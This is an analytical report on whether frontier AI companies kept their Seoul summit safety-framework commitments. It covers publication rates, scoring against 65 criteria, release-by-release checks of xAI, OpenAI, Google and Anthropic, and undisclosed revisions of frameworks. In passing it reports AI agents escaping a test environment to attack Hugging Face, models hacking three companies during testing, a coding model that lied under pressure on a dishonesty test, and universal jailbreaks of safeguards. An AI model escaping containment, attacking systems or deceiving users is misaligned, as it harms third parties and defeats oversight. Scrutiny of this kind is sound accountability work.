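The table combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of all 20 signatories, with the companies' publication dates and later evidence. The last four rows cover the companies that joined after the summit. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added new names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

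| Company | First framework | By the Paris summit | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | On time | Published |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | On time | Published, revised several times |
| Cohere | February 2025 | On time | Published |
| G42 | February 2025 | On time | Published |
| Google | May 2024 | On time | Published and revised |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | Partly | No framework for severe risks |
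| Inflection AI | None | Not at all | None by March 2026 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | On time | Published and revised |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | On time | Published |
| Mistral AI | None | Not at all | No full framework by June 2026 |
| Naver | 2024 | On time | Published |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | On time | Published and revised |
| Samsung | Framework for on-device AI | Partly | No wider framework |
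| Technology Innovation Institute | None | Not at all | None by March 2026 |
| xAI | Draft, February 2025 | Partly | Final version in August 2025, since revised |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None | Not at all | None by June 2026 |
| 01.AI | None | Not at all | None by March 2026 |
| Magic | July 2024 | On time | Published |
| MiniMax | None | Not at all | None by March 2026 |
| Nvidia | By mid-April 2025 | On time or up to two months late | Published |

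The publication date for Nvidia's framework is approximate. An earlier version of METR's index lists it alongside the framework that OpenAI replaced on 15 April 2025, so Nvidia must have published before then.

The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were willing to publish at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge can't have prompted those. But six of the other companies released theirs, or a draft, in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

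After that, progress stopped. The earlier version of METR's index lists six companies with no framework, and Stelling and colleagues list the same six about a year later. The most recent evidence covers only two of them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, gathered evidence up to 3 June for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that Z.ai still had no published framework and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

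The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but that does not fulfil its promise to publish a safety framework. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have no frameworks either, but they never signed the commitments, so the compliance rate should not include them.

### Three doubtful cases

IBM published a safety document summarising its existing AI governance practices, but METR does not count it as a framework for managing severe risks, which is what IBM had promised. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on Samsung devices.

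Both companies have a possible defence, though not a very convincing one. The Seoul text applies to "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced existing models, and a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to qualify. A signatory that builds no frontier models could argue that it has nothing to put in a framework. But the UK government announced that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks", and named IBM and Samsung among them. Cohere and Naver published frameworks even though they could have made the same argument.

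METR includes Cohere's framework in its count, but the risks the framework covers are malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating models, saying that research into those dangers is still immature. A strict reader could fairly question whether this is the framework on severe risks that Cohere promised.

xAI met the deadline with a document labelled a draft and released the final version six months later. Whether a draft counts depends on what the deadline was for. If the aim was to let outsiders see the company's plans, a draft does most of the job. If it was to bind the company, a draft does very little. Nor was the final version stronger in every way. Stelling and colleagues note that it dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025)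 describes the thresholds in xAI's framework as quantitative, but adds that the company did not specify how breaching one would lead to safeguards.

### Strict and generous rates

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. Ten had not fulfilled the whole pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists six signatories that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

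These totals fit METR's index, which shows that ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework or a draft. The six that fell short are probably the six that had published neither. The four in the middle had apparently published something that omitted part of what they promised. Meta published its framework a week before the summit but was still among the ten companies that failed on some component.

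| What counts as keeping the promise | Working | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Original 16, at the deadline* | | |
| Framework or draft published | 10 ÷ 16 | 63% |
| Framework published, drafts excluded | 9 ÷ 16 | 56% |
| Every component met, according to The Midas Project | 6 ÷ 16 | 38% |
| *All 20, later* | | |
| Framework published, or IBM's and Samsung's substitutes | 14 ÷ 20 | 70% |
| Framework published | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
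| Framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |

The fairest single figure for the publication rate is 60 per cent. Excluding IBM and Samsung because they have no frontier models would raise it only to 67 per cent (12 ÷ 18).

The 30 per cent in the last row comes from cross-checking METR's lists. Only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three elements in December 2025. The test may be slightly harsh, because METR looked for thresholds based on a model's abilities, while the Seoul text also allows ones based on estimated risk or on the setting in which a company uses the model. But METR counted a condition for halting even when the company had hedged it. The figure may be lower now, since the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause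 unilaterally.

So the compliance rate for the same pledge can be 70 or 30 per cent, even though no evidence is missing. The difference comes entirely from how much of the promise the reader thinks a document must contain to count as compliance.

### Scoring the documents against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, examined all 12 frameworks in much more detail. They drew up 65 criteria from safety practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They grouped these under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks, and governing the whole process. Within each heading, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

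Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, for 780 scores in total. One criterion is whether the company has described the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored 75 per cent because it lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

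Anthropic came first overall with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Amazon and Microsoft 18 each, Nvidia and xAI 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The "peer ceiling" in the table below is the score of an imaginary framework that copies the best-scoring company on every criterion.

| Heading | Lowest | Median | Highest | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
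| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The frameworks did best on procedure. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. Some also described the company's security in detail, especially Amazon's, which spent nearly three pages on it and named the encryption standards used.

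The companies scored lowest on looking for unknown kinds of risk, where nine got zero and the other three got at most 10 per cent. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent, because most companies described research they hoped to do. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and no company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

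The marks should be read with some caution. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed everything, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. As with the White House scores, the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of Google DeepMind's and Meta's. The marks cover only what the frameworks contain, not whether companies obeyed them.

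### How much the companies left to their own discretion

A low score on these criteria doesn't mean a company broke its promise, because the Seoul commitments didn't include having a risk executive or an internal audit. But some of the 65 criteria do overlap with the commitments, and scores on those suggest that even companies that published on time often promised less in their frameworks than they had agreed to in Seoul.

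The clearest case is the commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold. No framework scored more than 50 per cent on the matching criterion. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the rule might not apply if a rival's model could already do the same. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. The companies have a serious argument for exceptions based on competitors, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But they did not write such an exception into the Seoul commitments, and if every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards without breaking a rule.

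The thresholds are also hard for an outsider to test. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for quantifying them, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" usually had no definition. OpenAI, one of the exceptions, sets one threshold for AI that improves itself at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check whether this threshold had been met.

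### Whether aviation and nuclear power are a fair comparison

The obvious objection to a top score of 34 per cent is that the criteria were wrong for AI companies. Airlines and reactor operators learned to manage risk over decades, from accidents and from components whose failure rates engineers could measure. Nobody has comparable data on how often a chatbot would help someone build a weapon. A company that gave a precise probability might be making it up, and rigid commitments could tie it to tests that soon prove useless. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They call their criteria aspirational, say that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and allow that AI may need methods that do not exist yet.

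The peer ceiling helps to separate the fair part of the objection from the rest. No criterion can be impossible to write into a framework if a competitor has already done so, and a company that copied its competitors' best provisions would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The objection can therefore explain much of the distance between 54 and 100, but not the distance between 18 and 54. (The ceiling is probably a little too high. It takes the best of 12 marks on each criterion, which will sometimes be the one where the scorers were generous, and some of the best provisions come from companies that may never have to act on them.)

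The objection is stronger for risk analysis, where even the imaginary best framework scores only 39 per cent, than for governance, where that framework scores 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI uses more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept, and there may be no sound way yet to work one out. Governance measures such as giving an executive responsibility for risk, setting up a board committee and hiring an auditor require no new science.

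Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' updated frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. But it grades frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues, so any fault in that approach could affect both. The Midas Project also found the companies' thresholds vague, and its finding is better evidence because it judged the companies against the commitments they had signed in Seoul.

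## Checking a company's conduct against its framework when a model is released

A company could write an excellent framework and then ignore it. The best moment to check is when the company releases a model. A release usually triggers duties to test the model, protect it and report the results, and the company normally publishes a model card at about the same time. The check has four steps:

1. Find the version of the framework that was in force on the release date.
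2. List the duties that the release triggered.
3. Look for evidence on each duty, starting with the model card.
4. Record the company's explanation for anything missing, and see whether the framework allows for it.

The first step matters because companies revise their frameworks often. xAI (2025) dated the final version of its Risk Management Framework 20 August 2025. On 31 December it issued a renamed document, xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (2025), and xAI (2026) revised it in June 2026. Anyone who judged a model from August 2025 by the latest text would be applying rules that did not exist when xAI released it.

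Listing the duties takes the most judgement, because frameworks mix firm promises with descriptions of current practice and things the company "may" do, which it is free not to do. The firm promises are likely to concern the elements that METR found in most frameworks, such as thresholds and security for model weights. The law can add other duties. For example, California requires developers to publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

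Each duty then gets a label of met, breached or unknown, as before. Some duties need a fourth label, "disputed", because the company denies that the duty applied.

### xAI's ceiling on dishonesty

xAI's August 2025 framework contained something rare, a number that a model had to stay below before the company would deploy it. The number came from MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it. xAI's criterion for deployment was a rate of "less than 1 out of 2".

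About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives its dishonesty rate as 71.9 per cent.

xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer every question that shows no clear intent to do harm. It added that the result raised no serious concern, since it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It also rated the overall risk as low because the model was weaker than its predecessor, Grok 4, on tests of knowledge that could help in building weapons or hacking.

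None of this fits an exception in the framework, which set the ceiling for "system deployment" and did not exempt coding models. xAI also wrote in the same model card that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running the test. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it can act on a computer. xAI could have argued more convincingly that its MASK score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in coding work, because it ran the test as a conversation, without the software that lets the model edit files and run code. But xAI had chosen the test itself and could have changed the criterion before the release, so the release was still a breach.

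The other duties are less clear.

| What the framework set out | What the model card contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK | 71.9% | Breached |
| Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | No result for that test, but 0% on a broader set of harmful requests | Unknown, probably met |
| Training and instructions to refuse clearly criminal requests | A description of both | Met, by xAI's account |
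| Filters for queries about biological and chemical weapons | A description | Met, by xAI's account |
| A standing instruction not to deceive users | An instruction about harmful requests, with no mention of honesty | Unknown |

The compliance rate for this release is therefore between 40 per cent (2 of 5) and 80 per cent (4 of 5). Both figures overstate xAI's compliance, because they give the ceiling on dishonesty the same weight as a filter. xAI described only the first two rows as criteria for deployment, and the model failed one of them.

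The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes xAI for never directly acknowledging the violation, though xAI did publish the figure that proves the violation occurred. xAI had disclosed less a month earlier, when it released Grok 4 with no published safety tests and did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a model card existed. By late August there was a Grok 4 model card, which xAI cites in the model card for Grok Code Fast 1.

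### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of serious software flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But the model had passed all three of OpenAI's warning tests, so the company could not rule it out and applied the label as a precaution.

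The version in force was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Its table of thresholds lists three kinds of protection for a model rated High in cybersecurity: strong security for the model, safeguards against malicious users before an outside release, and safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment". The dispute is about the safeguards for internal deployment.

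OpenAI argued that this requirement did not apply, and did not claim to have met it. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for the internal-risk report the framework describes. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

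The text partly supports each side. The table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another, and the words "in conjunction with" autonomy appear only under risks, which favours the critics. But the only risk in that row that involves a model getting around OpenAI's own controls depends on autonomy, so it is not absurd to read the safeguard as an answer to that risk alone. Under a separate table, a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category needs a report on misalignment safeguards. If a High cyber rating were enough by itself to require that report, the rule would add nothing for cybersecurity, though it would still matter for biology.

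The framework lists a model's inability to act autonomously among the arguments for showing that a misaligned model is safe. This also counts against OpenAI, because it suggests that a company would make the argument about autonomy in its safeguards report, not use it as a reason for having no report.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is a useful outside reading because it was written when the framework came out, before the dispute, when nobody had a stake in this model. It lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but adds "probably". That qualification seems about right, since the critics' reading is the more natural one but the text is not as clear as they claim.

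Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that it did not, based on substitute tests and the opinion of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure the ability. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, supports OpenAI's judgment. It found that the model was still weak at long-term planning and completed none of the firm's most realistic attack scenarios. OpenAI's system card also includes a less reassuring finding from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

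OpenAI could not rule out that the model had dangerous cyber ability, so it applied the safeguards against malicious users. It also could not reliably measure the model's autonomy, but it resolved that uncertainty in its own favor rather than acting with the same caution.

| Duty | Evidence | On OpenAI's reading | On the critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of capability tests | Results in the system card | Met | Met |
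| Protect the model to the High security standard | A general description | Unknown | Unknown |
| Put safeguards against malicious users in place before release | Four layers of protection, with test results | Met | Met |
| Describe those safeguards publicly | A detailed description | Met | Met |
| Put safeguards against misalignment in place for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI called inadequate for this purpose | Does not apply | Breached |

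On OpenAI's reading, the last duty does not count towards the total, so the company complied with between 75 per cent (three of four) and 100 per cent of its duties. On the critics' reading, the duty does count, and the range is 60 to 80 per cent (three or four of five). A fair table would show both ranges.

"Met" in the third row means only that the safeguards existed. Outside testers hired to attack one layer found six complete universal jailbreaks, which worked on every forbidden request they tried. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI replied that it could still detect and ban people who used such jailbreaks, and judged the remaining risk low enough.

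### What happened to the complaint

Within days of the release, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as "confident in our compliance"; the company said the model had gone through its full testing process. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the framework. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release, which is a strong point whichever reading is correct. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

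No one had publicly ruled on the allegation by early December 2026, so it remains a watchdog's accusation and should be listed as "disputed" in a table.

California later investigated and sued OpenAI, mainly over a different event from the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In August 2026 the attorney general announced a formal investigation into a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment. The press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), adds that the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. The state sued in November. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) is based on unfair-competition and nuisance law and centres on the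 same attack. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, but no court has yet tested that claim, and the complaint does not resolve what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

In September, the Midas Project made a further allegation about OpenAI's Astra models. It said OpenAI had not published risk assessments that it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation does not address whether OpenAI carried out the assessments.

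### Google's late card and its unpublished tests

Google's two best-known cases also concern disclosure. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google called the first version experimental and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. That defence depends on what counts as a release. The public could already use the model, and was therefore already exposed to any risks that a safety report is meant to help people judge. But the White House pledge to report on new models set no deadline, so the delay seems more like a poor way of keeping that promise than a clear breach.

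On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Google first told The Midas Project that the updated Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. When asked again, Google said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" that showed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean Google had for seven days pointed to tests of the wrong model.

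That is plausible, but the scores alone aren't enough to prove it. The same model can do much better in a mode that spends longer on each problem, so a fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think. The jump still looks like a material increase in performance, and a new evaluation was probably due.

Google says it carried out a safety evaluation. If it did, it met the duty to test, and the remaining question is whether it had also promised to publish the results. The right entries are "unknown" for testing, since only Google's word supports it, and "not published" for disclosure. A single entry reading "released without a safety evaluation" would be unsupported, because nobody has shown that Google skipped the evaluation.

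### Promises kept

Cases where a company kept its promises deserve as much scrutiny as cases where it broke them, but they get much less attention. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its framework's stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which included filters to block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. The framework required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule it out.

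The safeguards have drawbacks for Anthropic, since filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Outsiders can test the filters by trying to get past them, but for most of the security measures they have only Anthropic's description. The entry should therefore be "met, by the company's account", the same as for xAI's filters.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is harder to classify. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. This was cautious, and Anthropic gave up other sales for the time being. But the restriction counts as compliance only if the framework required it, and by then Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make a model safe. If the framework left the decision to Anthropic, the restriction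 is evidence of good judgement but should not count towards the compliance rate. Likewise, conduct that looks reckless is a breach only if the company had promised to avoid it.

### A promise of computing power

Promises that aren't tied to a particular release need a different check. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than humans. It set up a team called Superalignment to work on this.

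A promise about resources can be written as a fraction:

share delivered = computing power used for the promised work ÷ computing power promised

OpenAI has not published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 or how much it has since spent on this research, but there is evidence about the early period. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

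That is good evidence that OpenAI was not on course to keep its promise in the first year, but the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI could in principle make up the difference through research elsewhere in the company. This may not be very expensive, because OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had in 2023, not of what it has now. Suppose a company had 100 units of computing power when it made such a pledge and now has 2,000. The 20 units it promised are 1 per cent of its current supply.

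### How companies respond to outside tests

Outside researchers often find problems shortly before a release or after it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, looked at what companies did next. They collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

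From these, they first kept 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86 per cent).

A company counted as having responded only if it documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly credited the outside finding for it. A company that fixed the flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without mentioning who had found the problem, counted as not responding. OpenAI's general promise, in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, to patch the gaps its outside testers had found would probably not qualify either.

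The figure of 25 out of 179 findings, or 14 per cent, is a lower bound on how often companies acted. It is not a compliance rate, because companies had not generally promised to answer every outside finding in public. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. The result is still worrying, because crediting a tester takes very little effort and security probably doesn't explain all of the silence.

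Governments did little better. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings to some extent, and only one case involved binding action.

### What a release check misses

The disputed duty in the GPT-5.3-Codex case concerned OpenAI's internal use of the model. The issue became public because OpenAI mentioned it in a system card written for the model's public release. If OpenAI had not released the model, it probably would not have published a system card.

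A company could have a perfect record on every public release and still handle its internal models badly. This gap is serious because some of the worst recent incidents involved models that no customer was using. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic's models were running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during testing. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

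The company also decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and that decision determines which duties apply. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. But if a company gave in to that pressure, a table built from its model cards would show the duty as "not triggered", and nobody outside the company would notice.

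*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company, with much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee has. METR carried out the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026.

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows what an outside expert with access to unpublished material can add. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to rule out misalignment confidently. A yes-or-no check would correctly record that Anthropic published the report and that a reviewer agreed with it, but miss METR's main point that the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model.

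### Turning cases into a rate

Watchdogs such as The Midas Project maintain running lists of broken commitments. These are valuable, but even an accurate list can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because it records only the breaches and not the total number of commitments.

The lists are also selective. Researchers look hardest at controversial models, and a complete model card published on time isn't news. Openness can even make a company look worse. xAI is on the list because it ran a test with a clear pass mark and published the result, but it is very hard to show that a company has broken a framework that promises only to keep risks "acceptable".

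A table with one row for each duty triggered by each release would solve most of these problems. Each row would give the framework's wording, the evidence, the company's explanation and the result. To keep the check fair, researchers would have to include every release in a chosen period and fix their list before looking at how the companies behaved. They would also need a rule for updates like Deep Think, separate entries for what a company did and what it disclosed, and two people to score the table independently.

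Suppose four companies each release ten models in two years, and every release triggers five duties. The table has 200 rows. If 120 duties are met, six are breached and 74 are unknown, then:

breach rate = between 6 ÷ 200 and (6 + 74) ÷ 200, or 3 to 40 per cent

compliance rate = between 120 ÷ 200 and (120 + 74) ÷ 200, or 60 to 97 per cent

A list of the six breaches would be the same whether the true breach rate was 3 or 40 per cent. The table would also show for which duties compliance is unknown, and so what companies should be asked to disclose.

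The published figures can fill in a small part of such a table, for xAI's ceiling on dishonesty. The Grok 4 Fast figures come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, and the Grok 4.1 Thinking figure comes from Gallagher.

| xAI release | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with step-by-step reasoning, 63% without | Depends on the mode |
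| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |

(Gallagher calls the 49 per cent an honesty rate, but describes it as just below the threshold, so it must be the dishonesty rate.)

xAI kept its promise for either one or two of these three releases, depending on how Grok 4 Fast is counted. The framework did not specify whether a model had to pass in every mode that customers could use. A strict reader would say it had to, since people can be misled in either mode. Grok 4.1 Thinking also passed very narrowly. It scored 49 per cent on a test of 1,000 questions, where chance alone could move the score by about three points in either direction, so a second run might well have put it over the ceiling.

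## Checking whether the promise itself has been changed

xAI's ceiling on dishonesty no longer exists. In June 2026 the company replaced it with a general test of whether each risk is "acceptable", and published no account of the change. A new model with Grok Code Fast 1's score of 71.9 per cent would now breach no numerical limit. Anyone who checked it against the current framework could truthfully report that xAI had complied on this point.

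A company that writes its own rules can always comply by rewriting them, though it may have a good reason to. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and in the next version of the policy it lengthened the interval to six months. A four-month gap would have broken the old policy but complies with the new one. Anthropic (2026), which disclosed the lapse itself, says it made the change because rushing makes the tests worse, which is probably true.

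The timing of another edit looks worse. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude theft by any sophisticated insider. Previously, it had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic announced both changes, so readers could at least debate them.

### Tracing 710 commitments

*Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how often companies disclose what they changed when they revise their frameworks. Zhu collected every public version of the 12 published frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs, announcements and redlines (copies with every edit marked). Seven companies had issued more than one version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 individual commitments across 12 of these pairs.

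A commitment here is any statement of what the company will, or may, do. For each one in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for additions. A change was material if it altered at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
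- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who must act
- how firm it is, as when "will" becomes "may"
- what the company must disclose
- what happens as a result.

Zhu did not count rewording that left a commitment's strength unchanged. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu classed it as weakened.

Each material change was then labeled announced, partly announced or silent. A change was announced if someone reading only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta, for instance, stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A change was partly announced if the company named the commitment, or its type, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft went from promising to review its framework every six months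 to every twelve, and called this "Adjusting the update cadence". A change was silent if the company's account did not identify it at all. OpenAI once promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version had only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

Two rates follow from these labels:

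strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in February 2026, contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce the other 27.

strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 58 ÷ 86, or 67 per cent

lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86, or 31 per cent

One of the 27 changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu applied the labels fairly generously. Anthropic never mentioned dropping its promise to delete model weights in some circumstances, but Zhu counted this as announced because the company had said in general terms that it was loosening its unilateral commitments. Anthropic's account was long, at more than 14,000 words, but itemised only three points.

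### What the companies left out

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
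| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four traced pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. *Silent Revision* therefore gives xAI no rate, which is lenient to the company that explained least. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall rates to 71 and 43 per cent. The table also omits the five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, which score zero automatically because a redline shows every edit. Zhu traced one of them as a check and found only five material changes, so including it would barely change the total.

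Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it elsewhere. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it doesn't measure how much the frameworks weakened as a whole. Including the new commitments lowers the share to about 48 per cent, though some of them may promise very little.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears (33 against 30 per cent), so most of the difference comes from companies describing weakenings more vaguely. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined a threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It later deleted the number and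 the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

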